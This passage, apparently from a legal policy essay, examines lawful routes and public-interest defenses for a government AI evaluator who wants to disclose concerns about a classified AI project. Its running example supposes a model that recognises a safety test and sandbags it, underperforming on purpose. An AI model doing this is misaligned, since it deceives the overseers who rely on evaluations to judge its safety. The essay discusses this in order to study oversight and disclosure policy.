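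For AI, section 8 has two further limits. It applies only to the Senate Intelligence Committee, so it might not cover a project run by an Energy Department laboratory outside the intelligence community. Most of the senators voting would also have little technical help, since each can normally have only two cleared personal staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. A release would work best if the committee asked the Senate to publish a short statement by the cleared reviewers, which senators could judge without understanding the test.

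A senator could also read a secret aloud in the Senate. Mike Gravel did something similar in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for such speeches, but Resolution 400 lets the Senate's ethics committee recommend punishments as severe as expulsion. An employee who unlawfully gave the senator the information could still be prosecuted.

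Congress can also order a release by statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) explains. In March 2023, Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to declassify information about possible links between a Chinese laboratory and the origin of COVID-19. No member of either chamber voted against the bill, and President Biden signed it. A bill to expose a President's own AI project would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

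### A conditional public-interest defense

If every lawful route fails and an employee goes public, a court could still decide whether she deserves punishment. Since 2001, Canada has had a limited public-interest defense for people permanently bound to secrecy. The accused must have acted to reveal a crime she reasonably believed someone was committing while carrying out government duties, and the public interest in disclosure must outweigh the interest in secrecy. Normally she must first have told the head of her department or the deputy attorney general, and then an independent review body, without getting a response within a reasonable time. She can skip those steps only if the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

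The order of these steps is sensible, but the defense would not help the evaluator, because ignoring signs of sandbagging is not a crime. The Tshwane Principles, which 22 organizations and academic centers published in 2013 as a guide for lawmakers, fit her case better because they cover dangers to public health and safety as well as crimes. They would protect someone who went public after an internal or oversight body had failed to investigate effectively, or because of a serious and imminent danger. She could reveal only as much as was reasonably necessary, and would have to reasonably believe that the public interest in disclosure outweighed any harm.

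Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, proposed an American version in a 2014 article that Kitrosser and Schulz (2021) cite. His defense would cover people who reasonably believed they were exposing substantial lawbreaking or "systemic error, incompetence, or malfeasance". This would suit AI testing well, since a project can follow every rule and still rely on a test that no longer works. Thoelecke also wants a narrow defense, for whistleblowers who disclose government malfeasance responsibly.

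A serious flaw in any such defense is that the court rules only after the secret is out. If the employee was wrong about the danger, no verdict can undo the disclosure. If she was right, she still has to risk prison on a jury's view of a technical dispute, probably with much of the evidence classified, and she would almost certainly lose her clearance whatever the verdict. Few people would rely on the defense, which is reassuring to security officials but also means it is unlikely to achieve much.

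A narrow version of the defense still seems worth enacting. It should never cover weights, algorithms, unrepaired vulnerabilities or instructions for causing harm, whatever the employee's motives. It should cover other facts only if she had used both the project's dissent procedure and an inspector general, and one of them had missed a deadline set by law or refused to investigate. The project could then prevent the defense from applying by answering on time. That would give its managers the incentive that the right-to-warn signatories wanted to give companies, without letting each employee decide that a process was inadequate.

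In the running case, the technical secrets are the test questions, the detailed scores, the wording that lets the model recognize the test, and anything about how the project trained the model. An unclassified summary could omit all of these and still include four facts: an evaluator disputed whether a safety test was reliable, her manager continued training without ordering another test, no outside expert had seen the results, and the project had not answered her dissent by the deadline. A rival would learn little even from the general suspicion that a model can recognize a test, because researchers discuss the problem openly. But the evaluator could not lawfully publish these facts on her own judgment if the project had classified them, and it might have classified even its own existence. She could submit the summary for review and wait up to six weeks, or challenge its classification and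 wait longer. Under a compulsory-summary rule, the classification officer would have ten working days to say which of the four facts would help an enemy.
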